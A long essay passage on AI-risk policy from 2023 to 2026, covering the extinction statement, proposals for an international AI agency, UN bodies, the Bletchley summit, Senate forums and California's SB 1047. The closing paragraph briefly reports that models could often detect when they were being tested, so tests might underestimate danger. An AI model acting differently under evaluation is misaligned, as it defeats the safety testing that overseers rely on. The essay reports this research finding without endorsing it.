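A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had admitted the danger but had not paused, and that "if anything they have sped up". In March 2023 the institute had asked the companies to pause and treated government action as a fallback. Aguirre now concluded that safety would "have to be imposed from the outside", and addressed lawmakers instead.

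## May to July 2023: the extinction statement and the proposals for an international agency

Two months after the pause letter, the heads of three leading AI companies signed a warning about AI. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit directed by Dan Hendrycks, published it on May 30, 2023. In a single sentence, the signatories urged the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", as it does with pandemics and nuclear war.

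The three executives were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader from Meta signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and Ian Goodfellow, one of the researchers who had advised the White House in 2016. Other signatories included professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, AI professors from Chinese universities, and a former president of Estonia.

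### A rank without a policy

Unlike the pause letter, which had raised several dangers and asked for a specific measure, the new statement named extinction and asked for nothing in particular. In a preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organizers explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text might create "common knowledge" that many experts took them seriously. An expert who is privately worried may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. Speaking up is much easier once experts know that their colleagues are worried, and that the colleagues know it too. Grace had described the same reluctance among her own colleagues five months earlier. In their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organizers said they hoped to move the subject further into the Overton window, the range of ideas that people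 can raise in public without seeming extreme.

Leaving out policy also allowed people who disagreed about a pause to warn together that the danger was grave. Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, could sign the statement alongside Altman, who ran the company the letter would have held back most.

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war made the risk a high priority but did not specify a response. Governments respond to the threat of pandemics with disease surveillance and vaccine research. They respond to the threat of nuclear war with a hotline between Washington and Moscow, inspections, arms treaties and occasionally force. Some of these measures cost very little, and others have shaped the foreign policy of great powers for decades. People who wanted a research program and people who wanted a worldwide halt could therefore cite the same sentence. Hendrycks was a little more definite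 in the press release, where he called for "the same level of effort" as the world had put into preventing nuclear war.

Like the pause letter, the statement gives no probability, so a signature is poor evidence of a high p(doom). The median estimate for extinction from nuclear war in the 2008 Oxford survey was only 1%, so someone who put extinction from AI at 1% could sincerely sign the statement, as could someone at 50% who thought it rather mild.

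The extinction statement still made the danger harder for officials to dismiss. In March, an official who read the pause letter could treat the danger as a worry of outsiders. By June, the people building the systems had said publicly that the risk of extinction was worth a global effort, and national leaders soon took up the warning. Officials who agreed that the risk ranked alongside nuclear war then had to decide how strong a response it justified. A 2% risk is enough to support that ranking, but it may not be enough to justify a halt.

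### The marketing charge

Some critics thought the executives were advertising. A company that warns its product might end the human race also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which helps attract investors. Critics had already called the pause letter a distraction, and this argument added a commercial motive. They could point to TIME's report that Altman had called for global AI regulation while pushing back against the European Union's proposed rules.

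Hendrycks told the Australian broadcaster ABC that he and his colleagues released the statement because the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*). Like the Future of Life Institute, he wanted governments to deal with present harms and future dangers together. He compared the moment to the years before the atomic bomb, when physicists began to discuss what they were about to make possible.

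The charge fits some signatories better than others. Hinton had left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers, and a professor of epidemiology gains nothing from OpenAI's market share. The charge also doesn't easily explain Meta's absence, since Meta, which sold advertising, had as much reason as its rivals to make AI sound powerful. But a sincere warning can still be useful to the company that gives it. The independent scientists' signatures are therefore better evidence about the danger than the executives' signatures. The executives' motives are easier to judge from the rules they were willing to accept, some of which OpenAI had described a week earlier.

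### OpenAI's agency for superintelligence

Altman and his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* on May 22, 2023. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for such systems because the technology might pose an existential risk.

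The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and inspects civil nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. OpenAI's version would have authority over any project above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, limit how widely they deployed a system, and set security requirements. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it find the projects. Altman and his colleagues gave no figure for the threshold. They suggested that companies first adopt some of the agency's likely requirements voluntarily, and that individual countries then put them into law.

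Below the threshold, companies and open-source projects could build models without licenses or audits. Altman and his colleagues thought the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies. They also wanted the agency to focus only on existential risk and let each country decide matters such as what an AI may say.

The proposal would have given an inspector the power to hold back OpenAI's most valuable future products, which would be unusual for a marketing effort, but it would have placed no burden on the company in 2023. Both sides of the marketing dispute could therefore cite it as evidence.

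The same text contains an early proposal for pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI progress without stopping it. The leading developers could agree to limit how fast capabilities grew each year, with the new agency backing the agreement, or major governments could set up a joint project and bring the existing efforts into it. OpenAI gave each idea only half a sentence, though both are much more intrusive than an audit.

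Altman and his colleagues rejected a complete stop. They expected enormous benefits from superintelligence, and they thought stopping it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" because it got cheaper to build every year and more groups were trying. They thought a stop would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even that might fail.

The second argument is about whether a ban would work, so a higher estimate of the danger doesn't answer it. It also counts partly against the agency OpenAI proposed. To find every project above a threshold, inspectors need to know where the large computing clusters are, and as costs fall they have to watch smaller and smaller ones. If they can do that well enough to enforce safety standards, they can probably enforce a cap too. The two policies would then differ in how much benefit people forgo and how strongly a country or company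 is tempted to cheat.

### Guterres and the Security Council

At a June 12 press briefing about disinformation, reporters asked António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, about the extinction statement and OpenAI's idea. He said he would be "favourable" to an agency inspired by the IAEA, which he admired for its expertise and for having some regulatory functions, "even if limited". But he pointed out that only member states could create one. The transcript is in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*.

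He also took the scientists' warnings seriously but did not want them to distract from the hatred and lies already spreading online. He doubted that fixed rules could work, because the field moved so fast that they would probably soon be out of date. He noted that the people developing AI were the first to call for regulation, and said it was "not clear what exactly some of them mean".

Five weeks later, on July 18, Britain used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the Council's first debate on AI. Guterres told the Council's *9381st meeting* (2023) that he welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN body. He now named three models for it, with very different powers: the IAEA; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets safety standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research. He also said AI would be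 harder to govern than nuclear or chemical weapons because powerful models were already public and could cross borders almost without trace, and because private companies led the field.

None of the three countries that mattered most to the proposal took it up directly. James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, set out four principles, announced a summit on AI safety for the autumn, and spoke of building on the many existing organizations. Zhang Jun of China supported a central coordinating role for the UN and said humankind must be able "to press the pause button at critical moments". He also wanted each country to be free to design its own system of governance, and he attacked countries that obstructed others' technological development, presumably meaning American chip export controls. Jeffrey DeLaurentis of the United States described voluntary guidelines, a White House meeting with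 AI companies, and a proposed declaration on military uses, but did not mention a new agency.

Russia's representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, opposed any supranational oversight body for AI and thought it would take experts years just to determine what the risks were. Brazil's ambassador thought the General Assembly, where every country has a seat, was a better place for the discussion.

Nobody at the meeting gave a probability. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences gave the bluntest warning, saying that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction, and that finding a reason for a superintelligence to protect people might take decades. He recommended that the Council consider a working group. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wanted governments to learn how to test AI systems first, and predicted that "grand policy ideas" would fail without good measurements.

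Manuel Gonçalves, Mozambique's deputy foreign minister, came closest to setting a threshold. He said that if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk, governments would have to negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor it. *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, the United Nations' press summary of the meeting, omits the "if", so Gonçalves appears to believe that the evidence already exists. The omission matters because the treaty he described depended on a finding that nobody had yet made. He did not say what would count as credible evidence or who would judge it.

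### From a scientific panel to a single laboratory

Researchers spent the same summer and autumn working out what an international body might do. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, described four possible bodies. A Commission on Frontier AI would help governments agree on the facts and see where international efforts could do the most good, provided it kept politics out of its work. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international standards for the most capable models. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop advanced AI and help poorer countries get access to it, and its technology might also help defend against AI that others had misused or failed to control. An AI Safety Project would speed up technical safety research, if companies gave it access to their models and gathering researchers in one place didn't waste their time.

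None of these requires much confidence that a catastrophe is coming. Ho and colleagues justified them partly by the benefits of spreading AI more widely. They considered it speculative that the Governance Organization and the Collaborative might ease the international rivalry that makes AI more dangerous.

In August, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a body with more power. Their International AI Organization would certify countries, much as aviation authorities check one another's safety oversight. Each government would license and inspect its own companies, and the organization would check that governments did so to a common standard. Members would refuse to import goods whose production relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialized chips.

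A similar system already works in banking. The Financial Action Task Force, which a group of rich democracies founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, rates countries on their laws and publishes the results. Although no treaty backs it, banks tend to reduce their business with countries on its blacklist, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes. The method works because most countries depend on the international banking system more than it depends on them. A country with its own chips and AI companies and a large home market would have less to lose, and the two leading AI powers are the only obvious examples.

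Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed the most drastic design in October, in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of the work people do. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world permitted to build advanced AI, and member countries would ban all other training runs above a fixed amount of computing power. Andrea Miotti worked at Conjecture, Connor Leahy's company.

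Governments would begin by ordering cloud-computing companies, which already track the size of their customers' jobs, to block runs above the limit. Later they would track the specialized chips as well and stop exports to countries that refused to join. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, probably about a twentieth of what OpenAI had used for GPT-4. This limit would have stopped developers from training models as strong as GPT-4, which the pause letter would have allowed.

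The consortium's scientists would work in one of the most secure facilities on Earth, cut off from the internet. They would start with models of about GPT-4's ability and look for equally capable designs that they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would move slowly to more capable ones, and if they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Member countries would share the benefits, starting with scientific discoveries. Programs for narrow tasks, such as reading medical images, could continue everywhere.

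Hausenloy and colleagues wanted a monopoly because they thought inspection would come too late. They thought an advanced AI might improve quickly during training and become dangerous before any test, whereas many proposals relied on testing finished systems. Similarly, governments control biological weapons before anyone engineers one. Someone who expects the danger only after a model goes on sale has much less reason to accept a monopoly than someone with the same p(doom) who expects it during training.

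Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledged some weaknesses in their plan. A single institution might make slower progress on safety than many competing groups. As under Yudkowsky's plan, members would have to keep lowering the limit on computing power. There was also little evidence yet that safer designs were possible, which weakens the comparison with their favorite precedent, the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Countries phased out ozone-destroying chemicals under that treaty, but industry had substitutes for them. Hausenloy and colleagues did not address political feasibility, apart from suggesting that the United States and a few other countries might start with their own moratoriums.

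*Taking control* (2023), a policy paper from the same month, proposed both the consortium and a worldwide cap on training compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) provided draft treaty language in November, and a more detailed draft followed in 2025.

| Design | Main power | What companies could still build | Risk it presupposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Publishes assessments | Anything | Enough to be worth studying |
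| Country certification | Trade restrictions on countries with weak oversight | Anything their certified government licenses | Enough to justify disrupting trade |
| OpenAI's agency | Inspects and restricts systems above a threshold | Anything that passes inspection | A real possibility of catastrophe from future systems |
| MAGIC | Monopoly above a compute limit | Narrow or smaller systems | A high risk that may appear during training |

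Some invented figures show how the choice among them could depend on p(doom). Suppose again that a catastrophe does 100 units of harm. A scientific commission has a downside of 0.01 units and removes 1% of the risk by helping governments decide a little better. Certification has a downside of 0.5 units and removes 10%. MAGIC has a downside of 8.5 units, mostly from products that nobody gets to use, and removes 50%.

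On these numbers, the commission is worth having if the risk is above 1%. Certification becomes the best choice at about 5%, and MAGIC at 20%. Someone who put the risk at 2% and someone who put it at 50% would both have signed the extinction statement, but the first would now want the commission and the second would want MAGIC. If a major power stayed out of MAGIC, and MAGIC therefore removed only 20% of the risk while certification still removed 10%, MAGIC would be preferable only above 80%. The case for MAGIC therefore depends heavily on its feasibility, which Hausenloy and colleagues chose to leave aside.

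### Objections to the nuclear model

Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis, specialists in international security, had rejected the comparison with the IAEA before the Security Council met. In *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, published by the British think tank Chatham House, they argued that AI and nuclear technology differ in both the evidence of danger and the means of control (Afina and Lewis, 2023).

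When governments founded the IAEA, the evidence for nuclear danger was overwhelming. Atomic bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and scientists could calculate what a larger war would do. But Afina and Lewis saw "no hard scientific evidence" that AI posed an existential risk. They wanted experts to study the possibility step by step, and they shared the worry that talk of extinction was diverting attention from present harms.

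The other difficulty was that AI is harder to control than nuclear material. A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and leave traces that inspectors can detect in tiny amounts. AI is mostly software, which anyone can copy, and it has countless ordinary uses. Afina and Lewis therefore thought IAEA-style inspection would not work.

On this point they were only partly right about the proposals being discussed at the time. They acknowledged that training an advanced model can require heavy investment and supercomputers, and OpenAI and MAGIC's designers wanted to monitor that training. Training also requires the kind of facility that Tegmark thought would be hard to hide. But no inspector can recall a model once someone publishes it, so an agency would have to act before release.

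Another problem with the nuclear model is that it is most lenient toward the United States and China, where the most dangerous AI projects would be. The IAEA's inspections are chiefly meant to stop countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five nuclear powers, including these two, and lets them keep their arsenals while they negotiate disarmament. An AI agency that exempted the two countries from inspection would miss most of the risk.

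Afina and Lewis preferred a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, under which developers would release products in stages after audits and risk assessments. Internationally, they wanted a body like the IPCC to gather evidence. This approach would suit someone who thinks the risk is low or unknown, but not someone who expects the first clear evidence to be a catastrophe.

By March 2024, the Carnegie Endowment considered the search for a single institution over. It instead expected a "regime complex", a set of overlapping bodies with no single authority above them, as already exists for climate change. Different groups of countries could work on scientific assessment, common standards, access for poorer countries, and security. A small group could act quickly where the whole UN would stall, and governments could start with voluntary codes while a treaty was out of reach. But such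 bodies can duplicate or contradict one another, and a country unhappy with one can turn to another.

Carnegie objected to an IAEA for AI partly on political grounds. The United States and the Soviet Union had accepted limits on nuclear weapons because each could destroy the other. The United States and China were racing to develop AI and had no comparable shared fear. As in Grace's model of the race, each side's restraint would then depend on its own estimate of the danger, so the p(doom) estimates that matter most for a treaty are those of a few leaders in Washington and Beijing.

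Carnegie still wanted governments to act before they were certain of the danger, however. Experts disagreed wildly about the danger from rogue AI, but even a small probability of catastrophe would presumably justify some insurance. Carnegie compared the problem to that of asteroids. Astronomers believe there are as many as 1,000 near-Earth objects more than a kilometer wide, have found 95% of them, and know that none of those is on course to hit the planet. They have found only 42% of the estimated 25,000 that are wider than 140 meters, any of which could destroy a city. Governments pay for the search because it is cheap and an early warning would be extremely valuable. AI risk is harder to monitor, since nobody can list the dangerous systems that might exist in ten years or track them as astronomers track asteroids.

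### What the UN created

Guterres appointed an advisory body of 39 experts in October 2023. They published an interim report that December and their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. *Governing AI for Humanity* recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, and several measures to help poorer countries use AI. The advisers considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one for the time being. They thought governments might need an institution that could monitor compliance and enforce rules if the risks became more serious. Neither the advisers nor Mozambique's delegate, who had made a similar conditional proposal the year before, specified how serious the risks would have to be.

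The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. According to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai, the panel combines existing research into a factual baseline for every country, and the dialogue gives all 193 member states, along with companies, academics and civil society groups, a place to discuss policy. The dialogue's mandate, which Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* reproduces, covers international cooperation and sharing "best practices and lessons learned", with particular emphasis on development goals and closing the digital divide.

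The panel has 40 members, who serve as individuals and do not represent governments or companies. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, co-chair it. When the United Nations (2026) released the panel's preliminary report on July 1, 2026, Bengio said that science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, whether on its own or in the hands of malicious users. The panel also said that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

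Governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on July 6 and 7, and the Security Council discussed AI again in September. The panel's first full report is due in 2027, and the United Nations (2026) has scheduled the next dialogue for May 2027 in New York. The panel most resembles the commission that Ho and colleagues proposed, which could be justified by a lower risk estimate than the other institutions researchers proposed in 2023. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can inspect a data center, license a model or order anyone to stop training one.

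## Mid-2023 to 2024: governments choose among the options

National governments could do more than the United Nations, because they can pass and enforce laws. Several leaders repeated the extinction statement's warning within months of its publication. They then chose much milder measures than a pause, mostly asking companies for little more than information.

The tone changed quickly. A few months before the statement, the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI. By June 2023, a federal research plan called for work on the "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence (AGI), as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* pointed out. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the statement online and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this".

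### Strong warnings and mild measures

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, cited the statement in her State of the Union speech on September 13, 2023. According to the Italian news agency ANSA (2023), she proposed a global panel of scientists, companies and independent experts, modeled on the UN's climate panel. She also called for minimum global standards for safe and ethical AI (Digital Watch, *European Commission president says Europe should lead efforts towards AI global framework*).

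Six weeks later, Sunak read the whole statement aloud at the Royal Society in London (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He had just published an official analysis of AI risks that included an assessment by the intelligence services. He described losing control of AI as the "most unlikely but extreme" case and told people not to lose sleep over it, since some experts thought it would never happen. But he thought leaders had a duty to act when the developers themselves were warning of the risks.

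Sunak's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, so that companies would no longer be "marking their own homework". His government had already put £100 million into the taskforce behind it. He was clearly not trying to slow AI down, since he promised almost £1 billion for a supercomputer in the same speech.

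Sunak was proposing to gather information before making a bigger decision, which is sensible if the information arrives before the danger does. Someone who thought a catastrophe was likely within a few years would have more reason to want restrictions in the meantime.

Britain hosted its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute had called it the best hope of slowing AI down. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or accidental, and singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology. The signatories agreed to study the risks together and encouraged companies to test their models and be open about their safety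 plans. The declaration doesn't mention extinction, a pause or any limit on training, and each country remained free to choose its own rules.

The American measure was more specific. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, required companies to notify the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The general threshold was about five times the computation OpenAI had probably used to train GPT-4, so it probably covered no model then on sale. The order allowed companies that filed the reports to train models of any size, including the models beyond GPT-4 that the pause letter would have stopped.

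These measures were cheap enough to defend at almost any risk estimate. The British economy produces about £2.7 trillion a year, so £100 million is about one part in 27,000 of its annual output. Even if a catastrophe cost Britain only a single year of output, a tiny fraction of what extinction would cost, the taskforce would be worth its budget if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by about 0.004 percentage points. That is about 0.007% of the risk for someone who puts it at 50%, 0.2% for someone who puts it at 2%, and 4% for someone who puts it at 0.1%. The testing might also help against ordinary fraud and hacking.

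People who put the risk at 50% could therefore support the institute, although they would probably consider it far too little. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported that others thought the government was already focused too much on speculative catastrophes and too little on existing harms. They disagreed with Sunak about priorities, and a different p(doom) would not necessarily have made them oppose testing.

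### Schumer asks for a number

Chuck Schumer, the US Senate majority leader, asked experts for their probabilities. He held nine private "AI Insight Forums" in 2023, and the eighth, on December 6, was about doomsday scenarios. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) reminded the participants of the letter calling for a six-month pause. He also asked whether other countries would follow if the United States acted to "prevent or slow" the development of AGI, an option that Grace had found nearly taboo a year earlier.

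Schumer then asked the seventeen participants to give their p(doom) and "p(hope)" for AGI in thirty seconds or less. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, reports from interviews with participants that some found it surreal to hear the term in the Senate. Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) says the answers were "all over the place" and that some people declined to give one. Schumer wouldn't tell reporters his own number, though he said some participants were less alarmed than he had expected.

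Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of MIRI, gave a figure in the double digits but did not think it was useful to be more exact. He told Miller that the odds of a coin flip (50%), two heads in a row (25%) and Russian roulette (about 17%) were all "unacceptably high". Bourgon's threshold for drastic action was evidently lower than all three, so finding out which was right would not have changed what he wanted governments to do.

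Several others answered zero. Stuart Russell, who had signed the pause letter, said they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. That is a reason to discount their answers, but their views may also explain their financial interest, since people who see no danger in AI are more likely to invest in it or build it. OpenAI and Anthropic also had a great deal of money at stake, yet the heads of both companies had signed the extinction statement. A literal zero is also a strange answer because, by the rules of probability, no later evidence can raise it.

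Russell also objected to the question. He called the threat "a decision problem", because people were choosing what would happen, not merely forecasting it. Schumer hadn't told anyone which policies to assume, so a low number, as with the published estimates, might mean only that the participant expected governments to act. Scholars have since argued more broadly against using such probabilities in policy.

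Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, declined to give a number for a different reason. She put doom from AGI in the same range as other hypothetical, unproven risks, such as a particle accelerator creating a black hole. But physicists had a good argument that their machine was safe, because cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth with greater energy for billions of years without destroying it. Nobody at the forum had an equally good argument that AGI would be safe. Russell told Miller that people were entitled to be skeptical only if they knew how to solve the problem.

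Despite her skepticism, Omaar (2023) used her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* to propose a research institute modeled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. The institute would develop tests for AGI, watch for its arrival and plan how to respond. Like many of the skeptics who wrote to the White House in 2016, she supported a modest precaution.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng gave his reasons the following week in a newsletter, *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (Ng, 2023). He thought the chance that AI would wipe people out by accident was "vanishingly small". As a test, he had given GPT-4 a fictitious function that would start a nuclear war, asked it to reduce carbon emissions, and told it that humans were the main cause. However he phrased the request, GPT-4 never used the function. This is some evidence about GPT-4, but it shows little about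 the more capable models that the forum was meant to discuss.

Ng took deliberate misuse, particularly biological weapons, more seriously. He argued that if AI speeds up one step that takes 10% of the work, at least 90% remains. However, if that step is the one that stops most people from succeeding, its share of the work matters little. Ng partly allowed for this by suggesting that developers exclude secret or hard-to-find procedures from their training data.

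According to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*, Todd Young, a Republican senator who helped run the forum, told reporters that there were many gradations between doomsday and safety, and he wanted a way to measure them. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) called for enforceable guardrails and faster research on alignment. He did not say how the participants' estimates had affected either recommendation, and someone with a p(doom) of 1% could have favored the research.

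### California's SB 1047

Congress passed no law on frontier models in the following year, but California's legislature passed the final version of Senate Bill 1047 at the end of August 2024. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced the bill in February. One of its sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the nonprofit that had organized the extinction statement.

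The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covers a model if its training takes more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the computing costs more than $100 million. The law blog Inside Global Tech noted that the bill drew on the executive order and used the same computing threshold. The bill also covers a model made by fine-tuning a covered one (training it further on new data) if the fine-tuning takes at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and costs more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the cost thresholds could change only with inflation.

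The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The same damage threshold applied when a model acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

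Before training a covered model, a developer would have to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and publish a safety plan explaining how it would test for critical harms. The developer would have to test the model again before release, and could not release it if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or enable such a harm. Independent auditors would check compliance every year from 2026. Developers would have 72 hours to report safety incidents, and could not punish employees who warned the authorities.

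If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model that only just qualified, the maximum fine would be about $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation, plus any damages a court awarded. The bill did not set a percentage above which a risk was unreasonable. Developers would judge that first, and a court might later decide whether they had taken reasonable care.

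An earlier, tougher version of the bill would have created a Frontier Model Division and required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, according to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). Lawmakers dropped both provisions in August, after Anthropic and others had asked for changes, but kept a rule requiring cloud-computing companies to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* reports that Anthropic had wanted that rule removed too. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, Anthropic (2024) said the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this.

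### Supporters, opponents and the veto

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill "the bare minimum". Companies would assess their own risks and could train a model without a license or official permission. Bengio and his colleagues wrote that the risks were "probable and significant enough" to require testing and precautions, and that some catastrophes might be only years away. They added that if the dangers were science fiction, as some investors had claimed, companies should not object to being accountable for preventing them.

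That last argument is only partly right. A developer's expected fines for causing a disaster shrink as the risk of one falls, but it would have to pay for audits, testing and legal advice even if the risk were zero.

Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, two Democratic members of Congress from California, thought the evidence was too weak for such a law. They argued that researchers did not yet have good tests or standards for AI safety, and that the bill focused on "speculative misuse" when people were already using AI for scams and fake pornography (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They thought the government could better prevent biological attacks by controlling the physical materials needed to make the weapons.

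They also worried about open models, which anyone can download and modify. The bill made the original developer responsible for taking reasonable care over modified copies, unless someone else had spent enough on fine-tuning to count as a new developer. A company has little control over what people do with a model once it is published, so it might decide not to publish. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, made the same objection. Lofgren and Eshoo added that a developer could still publish a model in another state and Californians could download it. Bengio and his colleagues noted that the bill covered every developer doing business in California, wherever it was based.

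OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill and asked for federal regulation instead, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called it premature and said it would duplicate federal work. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Employees at several leading companies disagreed with their employers and signed a statement that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", including wider access to biological weapons, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

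Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, mainly on the grounds that training cost and computing power are poor measures of danger. Newsom (2024) argued that small, specialized models might be just as dangerous as large ones, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. It would also impose strict rules on large models even when people used them for harmless tasks. He wanted rules that depended on where a system was used and what it decided, and that were based on evidence about how the technology was developing. He also said California should not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public.

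Newsom had a point about small models. Even if the agency had lowered the computing threshold, the bill would not have covered a model that cost less than $100 million to train. But his alternative was also flawed, because nobody can measure a model's actual dangers before training it, and some of the bill's precautions had to be in place before training. Developers do know in advance how much computing power they will use, although it is a crude measure of danger.

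Wiener complained that the governor had found the bill both too weak and too strong. His office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, includes a survey finding that 70% of AI researchers wanted safety to have a higher priority, but no p(doom) estimates.

### Did risk estimates cause the split?

The two sides openly disagreed about the size of the risk, but the probability that mattered was that of a critical harm, not p(doom). A critical harm could begin at $500 million of damage, one two-thousandth of the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise. Suppose the bill cost a developer $5 million a year for each model. It would be worth the money if it lowered the yearly chance of a $500 million cyberattack by one percentage point, or of a $50 billion biological attack by a hundredth of a point. Someone who put the chance of human extinction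 at zero could still accept that argument, and Lofgren and Eshoo's letter doesn't mention extinction.

Leaders' concern about extinction also doesn't predict their companies' positions on the bill. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the extinction statement, but OpenAI opposed the bill, Google raised concerns about it, and Anthropic cautiously favored it. Meta, whose leaders had not signed, also raised concerns (ThePrint summarizes the four positions). All four companies would have had to comply, so self-interest explains most of their resistance better than their beliefs about the danger. But it doesn't explain Anthropic's letter, or why employees campaigned for rules that their own companies would face.

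Cost is a plausible reason too, although the companies had already promised to do much of what the bill required. A voluntary promise is cheaper than a legal duty because a company can change it and no court can award damages for breaking it. Anthropic's support grew as lawmakers reduced the penalties and removed the new regulator, which suggests that the company cared more about the details of enforcement than about any new estimate of the risk.

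The objection about open models probably decided the matter for some opponents, but not for OpenAI, which kept its leading models closed. Lofgren and Eshoo had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal interference, but they made an exception for AI because they thought it affected national innovation, competition with China and future international agreements. Their case was weaker because Congress had no comparable law to offer.

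Differing views about the size of the risk therefore explain more of the disagreement between Bengio's group and the two members of Congress than of the disagreement among companies. They still explain only part of the first disagreement, because Lofgren and Eshoo might have wanted Congress to deal with the danger even if new evidence had convinced them it was grave.

### What became of the measures

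President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office (note in Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). The revocation ended the reporting requirement. Britain's institute continued under the name AI Security Institute, but other governments had become less interested in catastrophic risk by the Paris summit that February. In June 2026, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to work with the government on the security implications of their models (Rosen and O'Brien, *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*).

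In California, Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise on new rules. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly criticized SB 1047. Bengio (2024) had responded to her criticism in Fortune. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), described how much had changed since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, and OpenAI said that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Models could also often detect when they were being tested, so the tests might underestimate the danger. Lofgren and Eshoo had found this kind of evidence lacking ten months earlier.

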